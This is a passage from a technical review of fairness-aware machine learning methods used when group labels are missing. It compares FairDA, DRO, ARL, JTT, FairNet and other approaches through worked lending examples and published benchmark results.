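PCCS more than halved both gaps with little loss of accuracy. TFCS nearly closed the health-spending gap, but its predictions were much worse because Coston and colleagues chose a very large fairness weight to show how far the gap could fall. On the mobile loans, a larger weight did not reduce the gap further.

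Real group labels seem important for this approach, even if they come from elsewhere. *Fair Classification under Covariate Shift and Missing Protected Attribute* (2022) combined similar weights with features related to the sensitive attribute, instead of the attribute itself, and found little improvement over deleting those features.

### FairDA

FairDA predicts the missing groups and then trains adversarially on the predictions:

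1. An attribute classifier learns to predict group in the source.
2. A second classifier tries to tell from the first one's representation whether a person comes from the source or the target. The encoder learns to prevent this, so that the attribute classifier relies on patterns common to both.
3. The attribute classifier predicts a group for everyone in the target.
4. A separate encoder learns to predict outcomes in the target, while an adversarial head tries to recover the predicted groups from its representation.

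The source and target populations may contain the groups in different proportions, so Liang and colleagues also estimate the target's proportions. Suppose the classifier's average output is 0.8 for group 1 and 0.3 for group 2 in the source, and 0.45 for everyone in the target. If the features within each group have the same distribution in the source and the target, group 1 must make up 30% of the target, since 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45. That assumption is unlikely to hold for the lender with mortgage labels, because within each group, mortgage applicants and car loan applicants would need to have the same distribution of incomes and ages.

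Liang and colleagues prove that FairDA achieves demographic parity between the true groups if the final training step succeeds perfectly and two conditions hold. The first, which is usual for training on inferred groups, is that within each true group, the group classifier's errors are unrelated to the representation used to predict the outcome. They consider this reasonable because the two encoders are separate, but both use the same features.

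The second condition is meant to rule out random guessing, but the published version is too weak. It requires only that people labelled group 1 are not split equally between the true groups. If 70% of the population belongs to group 1, random labels meet this condition, because 70% of the people given either label truly belong to group 1. Removing information about such labels would not improve fairness. The proof requires the share of people who truly belong to group 1 to differ between the two labels.

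One test used 881 COMPAS defendants under 24 as the source and 4,397 older defendants as the target, with sex as the sensitive attribute. FairDA reduced the demographic parity gap from 12.8 points to 5.0. Without the classifier that compares source and target, the gap was 6.2 points, so most of the benefit came from an ordinary attribute classifier trained on the younger defendants. Liang and colleagues created all their source and target populations by splitting single datasets. Two datasets from different organisations would probably differ more, both in what they record and in whom they cover.

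Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, use a similar approach for text. They train a network to predict the sensitive attribute on another dataset, which can be a simple artificial one. They then penalise statistical dependence between this network's internal representation and that of the outcome-predicting network.

### Which gaps stay closed in a new population

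A model that is fair in the source may not be fair in the target, depending partly on which gap is used. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) studies populations where repayment rates within groups change, but the distribution of features for each combination of group and outcome stays the same. A recession that causes more defaults in one group might have this effect. Such a shift would violate the assumption behind PCCS and TFCS, because people with the same features would now repay less often.

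A group's approval rate is

(repayment rate × true-positive rate) + (default rate × false-positive rate)

Suppose half of each group repays, and a model approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default. It then approves 50% of each group. If group 2's repayment rate falls to 30%, the model approves only 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38% of that group, which creates a 12-point demographic parity gap. The equal opportunity and equalized odds gaps stay at zero because the true-positive and false-positive rates haven't changed. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful model can keep demographic parity after such a change only if the changes in the two groups happen to offset each other. In this example, both groups' repayment rates would have to fall by the same number of points.

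## Training without group labels and keeping the few for checking

A lender with few group labels can leave them out of training and save them for choosing between models and checking the result. The 800 people recorded as group 2 are a small sample for training with a fairness term. But if they are typical of their group and the model is correct for 80% of them, the lender can estimate its accuracy for the whole group to within about 3 percentage points. The lender needs different people for choosing and checking, because when many models are compared on one sample, the best score is partly luck. With 400 people for each purpose, the margin widens to about 4 points.

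Without group labels, training can only find people for whom the model predicts poorly and improve those predictions, in the hope that these people include the disadvantaged group.

### Distributionally robust optimization

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a small group has little influence on the model. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, instead used distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which minimises the loss of the worst-off part of the data. The developer needs to know only α, a lower limit on the smallest group's share of the population. The simplest version of DRO minimises

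average loss among the share α of people with the highest losses

No group of at least that size can have a higher average loss, whoever belongs to it.

Suppose the lender has ten applicants and sets α at 20%. One model gives them losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 1.0 and 1.2, and another gives everyone a loss of 0.5. Ordinary training selects the first model because its average loss is lower, at 0.4. DRO averages only the two highest losses, which gives 1.1 for the first model and 0.5 for the second, so it selects the second.

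Hashimoto and colleagues' own version considers every reweighting of the data within a set distance of the original and minimises the loss under the worst one. This amounts to minimising

C × √(average of max(0, loss − η)²) + η

Here η (eta) is a cut-off that training also adjusts, and C is a constant that grows as α shrinks. People with losses below η contribute nothing, and squaring gives the largest losses extra weight. With a cut-off of 0.5, the losses of 1.0 and 1.2 contribute 0.25 and 0.49. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) proves that this objective is never lower than the average loss of the worst-off share, which is never lower than the worst-off group's average loss.

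These limits can be loose. Suppose the ten applicants form two groups of five, each with one of the two hard cases, and both groups have an average loss of 0.4 under the first model. DRO still picks the second model, which raises both averages to 0.5. The reweighting version allows even more extreme cases. For a group that makes up 20% of the data, it allows a distance of (1/0.2 − 1)² = 16, although reweighting the data until only that group remains requires a distance of only 4.

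Hashimoto and colleagues tested DRO on an autocomplete system built from tweets in African-American and Standard American English. Crowd workers retyped tweets with its help and rated it. In a simulation based on their answers, DRO raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users who would stay from 70% to 85%. Retention matters because users who leave stop supplying data, so the next model may serve their group even worse. However, Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people with the highest losses may not belong to the groups that have historically faced discrimination.

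### Helping the worst-off group and closing a gap

DRO aims at max-min fairness, which means making the worst-off group's result as good as possible. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, and it permits inequality. Suppose a model is right about 90% of group 1 and 80% of group 2. Raising these figures to 95% and 82% would be an improvement by the max-min standard, although the gap would grow from 10 points to 13. Lowering both to 78% would close the gap but make predictions worse for both groups. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) calls this danger a "race to the bottom".

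A model can also be equally accurate for two groups and still treat them unequally. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, 50 of whom would repay, and the model makes ten errors in each. In group 1 it approves ten people who would default, and in group 2 it refuses ten who would repay. Its accuracy is 90% for both groups, but it approves 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2. The demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps are both 20 percentage points.

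The two aims are closer when researchers define groups by sensitive attribute and outcome combined, such as blond men. The lowest group accuracy is then the lowest true-positive or true-negative rate for any value of the sensitive attribute. If it is 81%, no equal opportunity gap can exceed 19 points.

### Adversarially reweighted learning

DRO treats any large enough set of people with high losses as a possible group. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, restrict attention to people whom a second model can pick out. Their method, ARL, alternates between two steps:

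1. The main model learns to predict the outcome from weighted data.
2. The second model, the adversary, gives each person a score f between 0 and 1 based on their features and true outcome. It learns to give high scores where the main model's losses are high.

The weights for the next round are

weight = 1 + f / (average f)

Suppose the main model often makes errors on applicants with short credit histories who repaid, and these applicants make up 20% of the data. If the adversary scores them 0.9 and everyone else 0.1, the average score is 0.26, so their weight is about 4.5 and everyone else's is about 1.4. Lahoti and colleagues found that a linear adversary worked best on their small datasets. A more flexible adversary can single out smaller regions but may overfit to outliers.

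They compared ARL with DRO and with Min-Diff, a fairness term that uses true sex and race labels to narrow the gap in false-positive rates. The table shows the lowest AUC among the groups.

| Method | Adult | Law school | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.867 | 0.790 | 0.674 |
| DRO, tuned for overall AUC | 0.869 | 0.683 | 0.616 |
| Min-Diff | 0.835 | 0.805 | 0.645 |
| ARL | 0.881 | 0.798 | 0.658 |

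Min-Diff narrowed the gaps, but on Adult and COMPAS it left the worst-off group with poorer predictions than ordinary training did. ARL gave that group slightly better predictions than ordinary training on Adult and law school, but worse ones on COMPAS. Lahoti and colleagues suspect that COMPAS has noisy outcomes. They also note that a linear model predicted race correctly for only 61% of people there, compared with 90% on Adult. However, about 86% of the people in Adult are white, so 90% is only slightly better than guessing "white" for everyone.

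Part of ARL's gain may come from correcting an imbalance between outcomes rather than between groups. On Adult, high earners are a minority, and ARL gave them high weights even when the main model was right about them.

### Training twice

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler method, JTT. The developer briefly trains an ordinary model, lists the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model on data that repeats those examples many times. A briefly trained model tends to rely on easy patterns, such as "blond people are women", so its errors include many people who don't fit them.

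The table shows worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. One task was recognising blond hair in CelebA photographs, and the other was detecting toxic online comments, some of which mention demographic groups. Group DRO uses true group labels in training to minimise the highest group loss.

| Method | Blond hair | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.2% (95.6%) | 57.4% (92.6%) |
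| DRO | 64.4% (82.5%) | 60.5% (92.5%) |
| JTT | 81.1% (88.0%) | 69.3% (91.1%) |
| Group DRO | 88.9% (92.9%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

JTT came close to group DRO on the comments, but Liu and colleagues note that simply balancing toxic and non-toxic comments did about as well. The photographs are better evidence that JTT finds a neglected group. The first model misclassified 95% of the blond men in the training data, who made up 0.9% of that data but 9.4% of the model's errors.

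DRO recalculates who is worst off at every step, so the examples it gives extra weight to keep changing. With its best setting on CelebA, it gave extra weight to only 13% of the blond men. JTT has the same problem if it updates its list too often. On a dataset of bird photographs, updating the list every 10 passes through the data gave a worst-group accuracy of 77.1%, compared with 88.6% for every 50.

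### Choosing the settings takes group labels

JTT users must choose how long to run the first round of training and how heavily to weight the examples misclassified in that round. Liu and colleagues chose these settings with a validation set in which every photograph had a group label, then tried choosing them by average accuracy, which requires no group labels. The table gives the worst-group accuracy on CelebA.

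| Method | Settings chosen by average accuracy | Settings chosen by worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DRO | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| JTT | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Both methods, when tuned without group labels, did worse than the ordinary model in the previous table, although Liu and colleagues had tuned that model with group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) lists JTT among the methods that use group labels in validation. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) found that every method it compared used group labels to choose the final model.

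A few labels can be enough. JTT reached 82.2% on CelebA with a validation set of 993 photographs. But if blond men are as rare there as in the training data, the choice of model depended on about nine pictures of them, so luck may have helped. On the bird photographs, JTT reached 86.9% with 119 labelled examples and 76.0% with half as many. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that validation results can be an unreliable predictor of test results even when the labels are correct.

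Lahoti and colleagues tuned both ARL and DRO without group labels, choosing ARL's settings by overall AUC. Tuning without labels may partly explain DRO's poor results on the law school data and COMPAS. If a lender instead tunes on the rows where group is recorded, it favours settings that suit the applicants who disclosed their group.

### When the hardest cases are wrong labels

A model can have a high loss on someone because the recorded outcome is wrong. If a clerk enters a repaid loan as a default, a model that correctly predicts repayment appears to be wrong. DRO, ARL and JTT would give this record more weight and push the model towards the clerk's error. Wang and colleagues warn that the "least advantaged group" may be mostly misclassified cases, and that helping them may do nothing for disadvantaged communities. Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether any method could be both fair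 to unknown groups and robust to such noise.

Lahoti and colleagues reply that random errors are scattered, so a simple adversary can't describe where they are. They tested this by flipping a share of the outcomes in Adult, with α set at 20%. ARL and DRO performed about equally well until the share of wrong outcomes passed 20%, after which DRO became much worse. Both methods lost accuracy as the noise increased, so the reply only partly succeeds. It also assumes the errors are random. If clerks wrongly record defaults more often for group 2, the adversary can find that pattern and raise the weight of the wrong records.

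Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, avoid using losses at all. They start from a small validation set with known groups and correct outcomes, and give its minority groups most of the weight. Optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another, then gives each training example a score s. The score is low if the example resembles validation examples with the same outcome. Its weight is proportional to

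exp(−s/τ)

where τ (tau) controls how sharply the weights differ. With τ at 1, an example whose score is lower by 1 gets 2.7 times the weight. The repaid loan entered as a default would look unlike the real defaults and get a low weight. Jo and colleagues report better worst-group accuracy than earlier methods, even with wrong labels concentrated in minority groups. But their method uses the labelled rows to set the training weights, so a lender would need other recorded rows for the final check. It would also need correct outcomes in the validation set.

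### FairNet

*FairNet* (Zhou, Liu and Jiang, 2025) adds a detector and a small set of extra weights, known as a LoRA module, to a trained network. The detector uses the network's internal representation to estimate the probability that someone belongs to the minority group. FairNet switches on the LoRA module to correct the representation only if that probability exceeds a threshold.

The extra weights learn from a contrastive loss:

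max(0, distance to own outcome − distance to other outcome + margin)

The first distance is between a minority member's representation and the average for majority members with the same outcome. The second is between that member's representation and the average for people with a different outcome. If the distances are 3 and 2.5 and the margin is 0.5, the loss is 3 − 2.5 + 0.5 = 1. Training reduces the loss by moving the member's representation closer to those of majority members with the same outcome.

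FairNet can train with all, some or none of the group labels. Its detector learns from the labels that are available or, if there are none, from pseudo-labels that mark people with unusual representations as the minority. If everyone's group is known, including at the time of the decision, FairNet needs no detector. The table shows results on CelebA from several rounds of experiments. The equalized odds gap in the table is the average of the differences between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate.

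| Group labels | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equalized odds gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.8% | 77.9% | 10.6 |
| None | 95.8% | 81.9% | 7.5 |
| 163 in training (0.1%) | 95.7% | 81.9% | 7.3 |
| 1,627 in training (1%) | 95.7% | 84.7% | 6.5 |
| All in training | 95.9% | 86.0% | 5.9 |
| All, including at decision time | 95.9% | 88.2% | 3.8 |

FairNet did almost as well with no group labels as with 163, while 1,627 labels brought most of the benefit of labelling the whole training set. When Zhou and colleagues applied the correction to everyone, worst-group accuracy was 87.1% but overall accuracy fell to 94.1%, so the detector protects overall accuracy.

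They explain this with a formula for the change in overall accuracy:

minority share × detection rate × minority's gain − majority share × false alarm rate × majority's loss

Suppose the minority is 20% of the population, and the detector flags 90% of the minority and 5% of the majority. If the correction raises accuracy by 10 points for flagged minority members and lowers it by 2 points for flagged majority members, overall accuracy rises by 1.8 − 0.08, or about 1.7 points.

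In the published results, when every group was known and there were therefore no false alarms, worst-group accuracy rose by 10.3 points and overall accuracy by 0.1. By the formula, the minority would then be about 1% of the data. Zhou and colleagues define the groups as people with and without blond hair, but blond people appear in about 15% of CelebA's training photographs, so the worst group was probably a smaller one, such as blond men.

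The task in this test is to predict gender, with hair colour as the sensitive attribute. The results on HateXplain are more relevant because Zhou and colleagues corrected first for race and then for gender. With the language model BERT, the equalized odds gap fell from 20.1 to 9.8 points for race and from 12.9 to 8.2 for gender, with almost no change in accuracy. With the smaller DistilBERT, both gaps also fell, but the demographic parity gap for gender rose from 7.4 to 12.9.

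The paper is also unclear about how it sets the threshold. It describes balancing the detector's true-positive and false-positive rates on validation data, which requires group labels, but the versions with few or no labels supposedly have no group labels in that data.

### Grad2Fair

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Fair*, adapt the idea of training twice to networks of people, without using group labels:

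1. Train a first model mainly on the people it is most confident about, which makes it rely more heavily on easy patterns.
2. For each person it gets wrong, measure how sharply the loss changes when their features change slightly, and rescale this to a number k between 0 and 1.
3. Train a second model in which these people have a weight of 1 + λk and everyone else has a weight of 1. Here λ sets the strength of the correction.

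Zhu and colleagues measure fairness by the gaps between groups, not by worst-group accuracy as some other methods do. With a standard graph network, the demographic parity gap on Credit fell from 11.9 to 4.7 points and accuracy rose from 73.8% to 75.0%, although the gap varied widely over the five runs. On Pokec-n, the gap fell from 2.8 to 0.9 points and accuracy fell from 68.6% to 67.2%. With another type of network, predictions on a dataset of bail decisions became much worse.

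For Credit and Pokec-n, Zhu and colleagues report results from a version without the first step, because dropping it made the model fairer. They could tell it was fairer only by measuring the gap between known groups, so choosing the version required group labels even though training didn't.

They also propose a way to measure bias without group labels. They plot how sharply the loss changes for each misclassified person and measure the distance between the two highest peaks, assuming that each peak represents a group. On three families of artificial datasets, this distance correlated strongly with the bias built into the data (0.87 to 0.90). On Pokec-z, however, the two groups' distributions overlapped completely, so the peaks could not have revealed a gap between them.

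## How the approaches compare on bias, accuracy and robustness

Most experiments on missing group labels compare one new method with a few rivals. Kenfack and colleagues ran a broader comparison when they tested FairDSR. They treated a random 20% of each dataset as the rows with recorded groups and used these only to train the attribute classifier. They trained the outcome model, a logistic regression, on 70% of the remaining rows and tested it on the other 30%, where they knew the true groups. They repeated the whole procedure seven times.

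The table gives the average accuracy and demographic parity gap, with the spread between runs after each ± sign. The sensitive attribute is gender on Adult and race on COMPAS. "Plain attribute classifier" means the fairness constraint used every pseudo-label as if it were true.

| Method | Adult, accuracy | Adult, gap (points) | COMPAS, accuracy | COMPAS, gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 85.1% ± 0.8 | 17.1 ± 0.4 | 68.1% ± 1.1 | 28.5 ± 2.6 |
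| True groups | 82.9% ± 0.2 | 0.5 ± 0.4 | 63.4% ± 0.9 | 3.2 ± 1.1 |
| Plain attribute classifier | 82.9% ± 0.2 | 0.9 ± 0.5 | 63.4% ± 0.5 | 4.9 ± 0.8 |
| CGL | 83.4% ± 0.2 | 0.9 ± 0.6 | 61.2% ± 1.9 | 3.2 ± 1.4 |
| FairDSR (certain) | 83.0% ± 0.4 | 0.7 ± 0.5 | 67.6% ± 0.9 | 8.5 ± 1.6 |
| FairDSR (weighted) | 84.6% ± 0.3 | 3.2 ± 1.3 | 67.2% ± 0.9 | 2.7 ± 1.6 |
| FairDSR (uncertain) | 82.5% ± 1.3 | 10.6 ± 3.6 | 67.1% ± 0.9 | 27.2 ± 1.6 |
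| FairDA | 80.9% ± 0.9 | 8.7 ± 2.8 | 66.8% ± 1.9 | 22.9 ± 1.8 |
| FairRF | 83.8% ± 0.2 | 16.2 ± 1.5 | 66.9% ± 0.1 | 28.9 ± 0.3 |
| Adversarial reweighting (ARL) | 85.0% ± 0.2 | 17.3 ± 1.3 | 67.2% ± 0.9 | 29.0 ± 1.6 |
| DRO | 82.3% ± 0.3 | 18.4 ± 4.2 | 67.2% ± 1.0 | 28.2 ± 2.6 |

### Adult: a four-way tie

On Adult, true groups, the plain attribute classifier, CGL and FairDSR (certain) each left a gap below 1 point. The differences between them are no larger than the spread between runs, so the table does not show that any of them is fairer than the others. A lender with similar data would lose little by using the plain attribute classifier.

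FairDSR (weighted) removed about four-fifths of the gap, leaving 3.2 points, while its accuracy fell by only half a point, to 84.6%. A lender could reach the same gap by applying the unconstrained model to a random 14% of applicants and the plain-classifier model to the rest, but accuracy would then be about 83.2%. The weighted variant's higher accuracy is therefore not just the result of a looser constraint.

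ARL and DRO do not aim at equal approval rates, and neither narrowed the gap. In the Adult comparison in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, ARL widened the gap from 8.9 to 14.1 points while slightly raising accuracy. Deleting the features most related to gender narrowed the gap only to 7.1 points and lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 80.1%.

The unconstrained gap in that paper was about half the 17.1 points that Kenfack and colleagues measured, although both used Adult with gender. Differences in data preparation or model fitting can evidently change the starting gap this much, so gaps from different papers should not be ranked together. That paper also reports 5.8 points for both its own method and a model given the true groups, but this does not show that the two are equally fair, because the method's figure is a different measure based on the groups it inferred.

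### COMPAS: a different order

The attribute classifier was right for 85% of people on Adult but only 72% on COMPAS. On COMPAS, using the plain classifier's predicted groups left a gap 1.7 points larger than using the true groups, slightly more than the spread. FairDSR (certain) had an even larger gap but was over 4 points more accurate than either. The weighted variant of FairDSR did best overall and had a smaller gap than FairDSR (certain), which had the smaller gap of the two on Adult.

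Strangely, the weighted variant was also 3.8 points more accurate than the model trained with true groups, at about the same gap. Both methods fit logistic regressions of the same form, so training with true groups could have produced the same model. Its lower accuracy probably comes from how tightly the training enforced the constraint, so the result is not evidence that missing labels help.

Two features of the experimental design favour FairDSR. Kenfack and colleagues tuned its uncertainty threshold for each dataset but ran the rival methods with the settings recommended in their papers. They also had to write their own version of FairDA, and they tested it on rows with and without recorded sensitive attributes that came from the same population, so there was no difference between populations for it to adapt to.

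The paper's equalized odds figures are less reliable than its demographic parity figures. Its formula for equalized odds adds the difference in false-positive rates to the equal opportunity gap, so the total should never be smaller than that gap, but several rows report a smaller value.

### Changing the model or the data

When Kenfack and colleagues replaced the logistic regression on Adult with a small neural network, the methods were no longer tied. The plain classifier left a gap of 2.9 points, compared with 0.9 for both CGL and FairDSR (certain) and 0.6 for true groups. These differences are larger than the spread for the plain classifier and CGL. A flexible model may more easily satisfy the constraint for the inferred groups without satisfying it for the true ones.

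On CelebA, with "attractive" as the outcome, the plain classifier had a gap of 0.8 points, matching true groups, and was more accurate (80.0% against 78.2%). However, the published spread of 3.6 points for its gap is impossible for seven runs that average 0.8. The law school data had almost no gap to correct, but DRO still reduced accuracy there. Its accuracy averaged 58.0% and varied by 22 points between runs, while the unconstrained model reached 79.3%.

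Results also depended on the attribute classifier. In a separate test with random forests as outcome models, nearest-neighbour imputation gave the worst balance of accuracy and fairness on Adult, COMPAS and the law school data. But on CelebA, where it identified gender correctly for 95% of people, it did about as well as using the true labels.

### How accurate the inferred groups need to be

Researchers at Georgetown University varied the accuracy of the inferred groups directly in *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025). They tested six fairness methods:

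- resampling and reweighting, which change how much each group counts in training
- the disparate impact remover, which makes the groups' features more alike
- adversarial debiasing and exponentiated gradient, which act during training
- the threshold optimizer, which adjusts decisions afterwards by the method of Hardt and colleagues

Researchers flipped group labels in COMPAS and a dataset of 30,000 credit card clients to produce eleven levels of label accuracy, from 0% to 100%. They measured fairness as the ratio between the groups' rates of positive decisions. Our lender's ratio would be 40/60, or 67%. Under a common rule of thumb, 80% or more is acceptable.

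The benefit faded gradually as the inferred group labels became less accurate. At 70–80% accuracy, the six methods performed similarly. Above 90%, the threshold optimizer was best. Below 50%, the four methods that use group only in training made the models less fair, because they were mostly helping the wrong group. The other two methods also use the inferred group at decision time. They recovered as accuracy approached zero, because labels that are almost always wrong amount to swapping the two groups' names in both training and decisions, which doesn't affect the result.

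The researchers recommend using inferred groups only when the classifier that infers them is at least 75% accurate. At that level, all six methods were fairer than the unconstrained model on every dataset, and accuracy changed by less than 2%. But they chose 75% because it is typical of real classifiers, and they did not identify it as the point where the benefit ends.

An accuracy of 75% can be too low for a small group. If the errors are unrelated to the decision, the shrinkage factor at this accuracy is 0.5 when the two groups are equal in size, but only about 0.2 when one group makes up 10% of the population. A lender that trained until the measured gap was 2 points could have a true gap of 4 points in the first case and over 9 in the second.

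### Real classifiers instead of random flips

The same study also used three existing classifiers to infer the genders of 736 politicians, in a task that predicted their party from their tweets. The table shows the fairness ratio with genders inferred by the classifier that reads both tweets and images, which was right for 83% of men and 68% of women. Without any fairness method, the ratio was 52%.

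| Method | Inferred gender | True gender | Share of the improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 69.3% | 89.9% | 46% |
| Reweighting | 71.8% | 90.8% | 51% |
| Disparate impact remover | 67.2% | 84.3% | 47% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 68.1% | 86.2% | 47% |
| Exponentiated gradient | 73.3% | 89.4% | 57% |
| Threshold optimizer | 71.3% | 93.9% | 46% |

Using inferred gender brought roughly half the improvement that using true gender did. Every method passed the 80% mark with true gender, but none did with inferred gender. The ranking of the methods is much less certain because the test set contained about 147 people, a fifth of the data.

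These results raise doubts about the researchers' advice to use the disparate impact remover when the classifier is only about 75% accurate. They call it the least sensitive method because its score falls least when inferred groups replace true ones. Here, that is partly because its score with true gender was already the lowest of the six, which left it less room to fall. Its score was also the lowest with gender inferred by this classifier.

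The study also concludes that biased errors in the inferred groups do little harm, but the biased errors it simulated were simply more common in one group than the other. Within each group, people were still mislabelled at random. Errors that depend on the decision or on a person's features can do much more harm, as the earlier examples with neighbourhoods and pseudo-labels showed.

### How many labels each approach needs

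When Kenfack and colleagues reduced the share of Adult records that include gender from 20% to 3%, or about 1,465 people, FairDSR's accuracy fell slightly and its fairness stayed about the same. However, gender is easy to predict on Adult, so an attribute classifier needs few examples.

The results for images were much worse in *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (Moslemi, Dashtbayaz and colleagues, 2026). Dataset distillation compresses a large training set into a few artificial examples that train a model almost as well. Ordinary distillation matches the average of all the data, which mostly reflects the largest group. The paper's method, COBRA, matches an average in which every group counts equally, so it needs group labels.

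Some of the images' group labels were hidden. An algorithm then clustered the images by their pixels alone, and each unlabelled image was assigned the most common group among the labelled images in its cluster. The table shows the largest accuracy gap between groups on any class, in percentage points, for models trained on ten artificial images per class.

| Images (groups) | Ordinary distillation | COBRA, all labels | 75% known | 50% known | 25% known | 10% known | 5% known |
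|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (digit colour) | 100.0 | 14.7 | 18.2 | 20.5 | 30.4 | 48.3 | 54.7 |
| Clothing | 100.0 | 33.8 | 38.5 | 42.0 | 60.5 | 73.5 | 81.3 |
| Faces (demographic group) | 44.8 | 15.7 | 34.6 | 39.3 | 35.5 | 38.8 | 41.6 |
| Objects (colour or greyscale) | 56.3 | 20.2 | 43.5 | 47.9 | 49.1 | 53.6 | 52.9 |

With 75% of labels known, COBRA kept over 90% of its improvement on the digits and clothing but only 35% on the faces and objects. Clustering by pixels can pick out a coloured digit or background but is a poor way to find demographic groups. Accuracy on the faces in this setting was also lower than with ordinary distillation (62.1% against 65.1%).

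Moslemi and colleagues also tested random errors, which did less harm. With 20% of labels wrong at random, the gap was 28.1 points for faces and 31.5 for objects. When 75% of labels were known and clustering inferred the rest, at most 25% of all labels could be wrong, yet the gaps were 34.6 points for faces and 43.5 for objects. This agrees with CGL's evidence that errors with a pattern are worse than random ones.

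One result suggests that COBRA's benefit does not come only from group information. With two groups and half the group labels wrong, a label gives no information about the true group, yet COBRA's gap for objects was still only 37.0 points, compared with 56.3 for ordinary distillation. The paper does not explain this, and it has no results for using only the known labels.

### Leaving the blanks empty

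*A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021) hid 90% of the gender labels in the Adult dataset at random and calculated the fairness term on the remaining 10%, about 3,000 people. The paper's method, FERMI, balanced accuracy and fairness only slightly worse than it did with every label. The other methods tested barely improved on a naive baseline.

The difference probably arises because models often learn from small batches of data. If a batch of 100 people contains ten with a recorded gender, perhaps three of them women, the gap within the batch is mostly chance. FERMI uses an estimate that is correct on average even in small batches. It succeeded here on Adult with far fewer labels than CelebA had left, which also fits the suggestion that *FairSplit* became less fair on CelebA because its fairness terms lost weight.

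Having few labels creates another problem when the developer has promised to keep the gap below a limit. Shah, Shen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Group Fairness with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* that a model can meet the limit on the recorded rows but exceed it when everyone is included. Suppose our lender has 3,000 recorded people in group 1 and 800 in group 2, all representative of their groups. Its estimate of the gap has a standard error of about 2 points. If training stops when the measured gap reaches a limit of 5 points, the true gap is above 5 about half the time. To be 95% sure of staying below the limit, the lender would have to reduce the measured gap to about 1.7 points.

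Shah and colleagues build in a safety margin by drawing many random subsamples of the rows with a recorded sensitive attribute and requiring the model to meet the fairness limit on every one. Stricter limits usually reduce accuracy, but Shah and colleagues prove that the extra protection sometimes does not when group labels are missing completely at random. The subsamples reproduce only chance error, so if the people who disclosed their group are unrepresentative, every subsample is unrepresentative in the same way.

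### When the classifier meets a new population

There is very little evidence on what happens when an attribute classifier is trained on one population and a lender uses it on another. Kenfack and colleagues split each dataset at random, and the Georgetown simulations only flipped labels. The closest training experiment is the FairDA test on younger and older COMPAS defendants, where most of the benefit remained without adaptation.

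Other studies cover measurement rather than training. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* applies ready-made classifiers to other datasets. The classifiers that infer race from names were right for 68.85% of people on average, below the 75% that the Georgetown researchers recommend, and one that infers gender from faces was right for 92.55%. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) varies how closely group and outcome are linked in the training data. At the extreme, a model can confuse the two.

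A change in group sizes alone can make a good classifier of group membership misleading. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), a survey, calls this "demographic shift" and says that a model that was fair before the change may be unfair afterward. Suppose 40% of applicants in a city belong to group 2, and the classifier correctly gives people with certain features a 50% probability of belonging to it. In a town where only 10% of applicants belong to group 2, the same features imply a probability of 14%, assuming that each group's features are distributed as in the city. A lender that knows the town's group shares can make this correction. If the features within each group are distributed differently, the lender needs new data from the town with group membership recorded.

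### The methods side by side

The table draws on the experiments in this and earlier sections. Accuracy losses are relative to an unconstrained model unless otherwise noted in the cell. They come from different datasets, so they show the rough size of each loss but cannot be used to rank the approaches.

| Method | What must be recorded | What it assumes about missingness | Typical cost in accuracy | How it fails |
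|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting unrecorded rows | Group and outcome for some people | People who disclose are typical of their group | 8 points below CGL with 10% recorded (UTKFace) | Closes the wrong gap if disclosure depends on the decision; loses small groups |
| Fairness term on recorded rows, prediction loss on all | Group for some people | The same | 3–4 points of average precision with 10–30% missing (CelebA) | The term can weaken as labels disappear |
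| Weighting recorded rows | Group for some people, and whatever drives disclosure | Missing at random given the recorded information | Little evidence from fair training | Poor estimates of disclosure produce extreme weights |
| Plain pseudo-labels | Group for some people | Disclosure does not depend on group among people with the same features | 2 points (Adult), 5 (COMPAS) | Closes the gap between inferred groups but not true ones |
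| CGL and FairDSR | The same | The same | 0.5–2 points (Adult), 0.5–7 (COMPAS) | Keeps confident mistakes; may neglect people whose group is uncertain |
| Joint model of outcome and group | Group for some people | Varies; Fair-SS-VAE lets disclosure depend on group alone | 0–4 points (networks of people) | Training can change the guessed groups instead of the decisions |
| Linked models for each group | Group for everyone in published tests | Not tested with missing labels | Under 2 points for the constraint, but needs replication | Wrong groups blur the models together |
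| Labels from another task | Group on the second task | None for the target task | Under 1 point of F1 | The fairness may not carry over, and nobody can tell without target labels |
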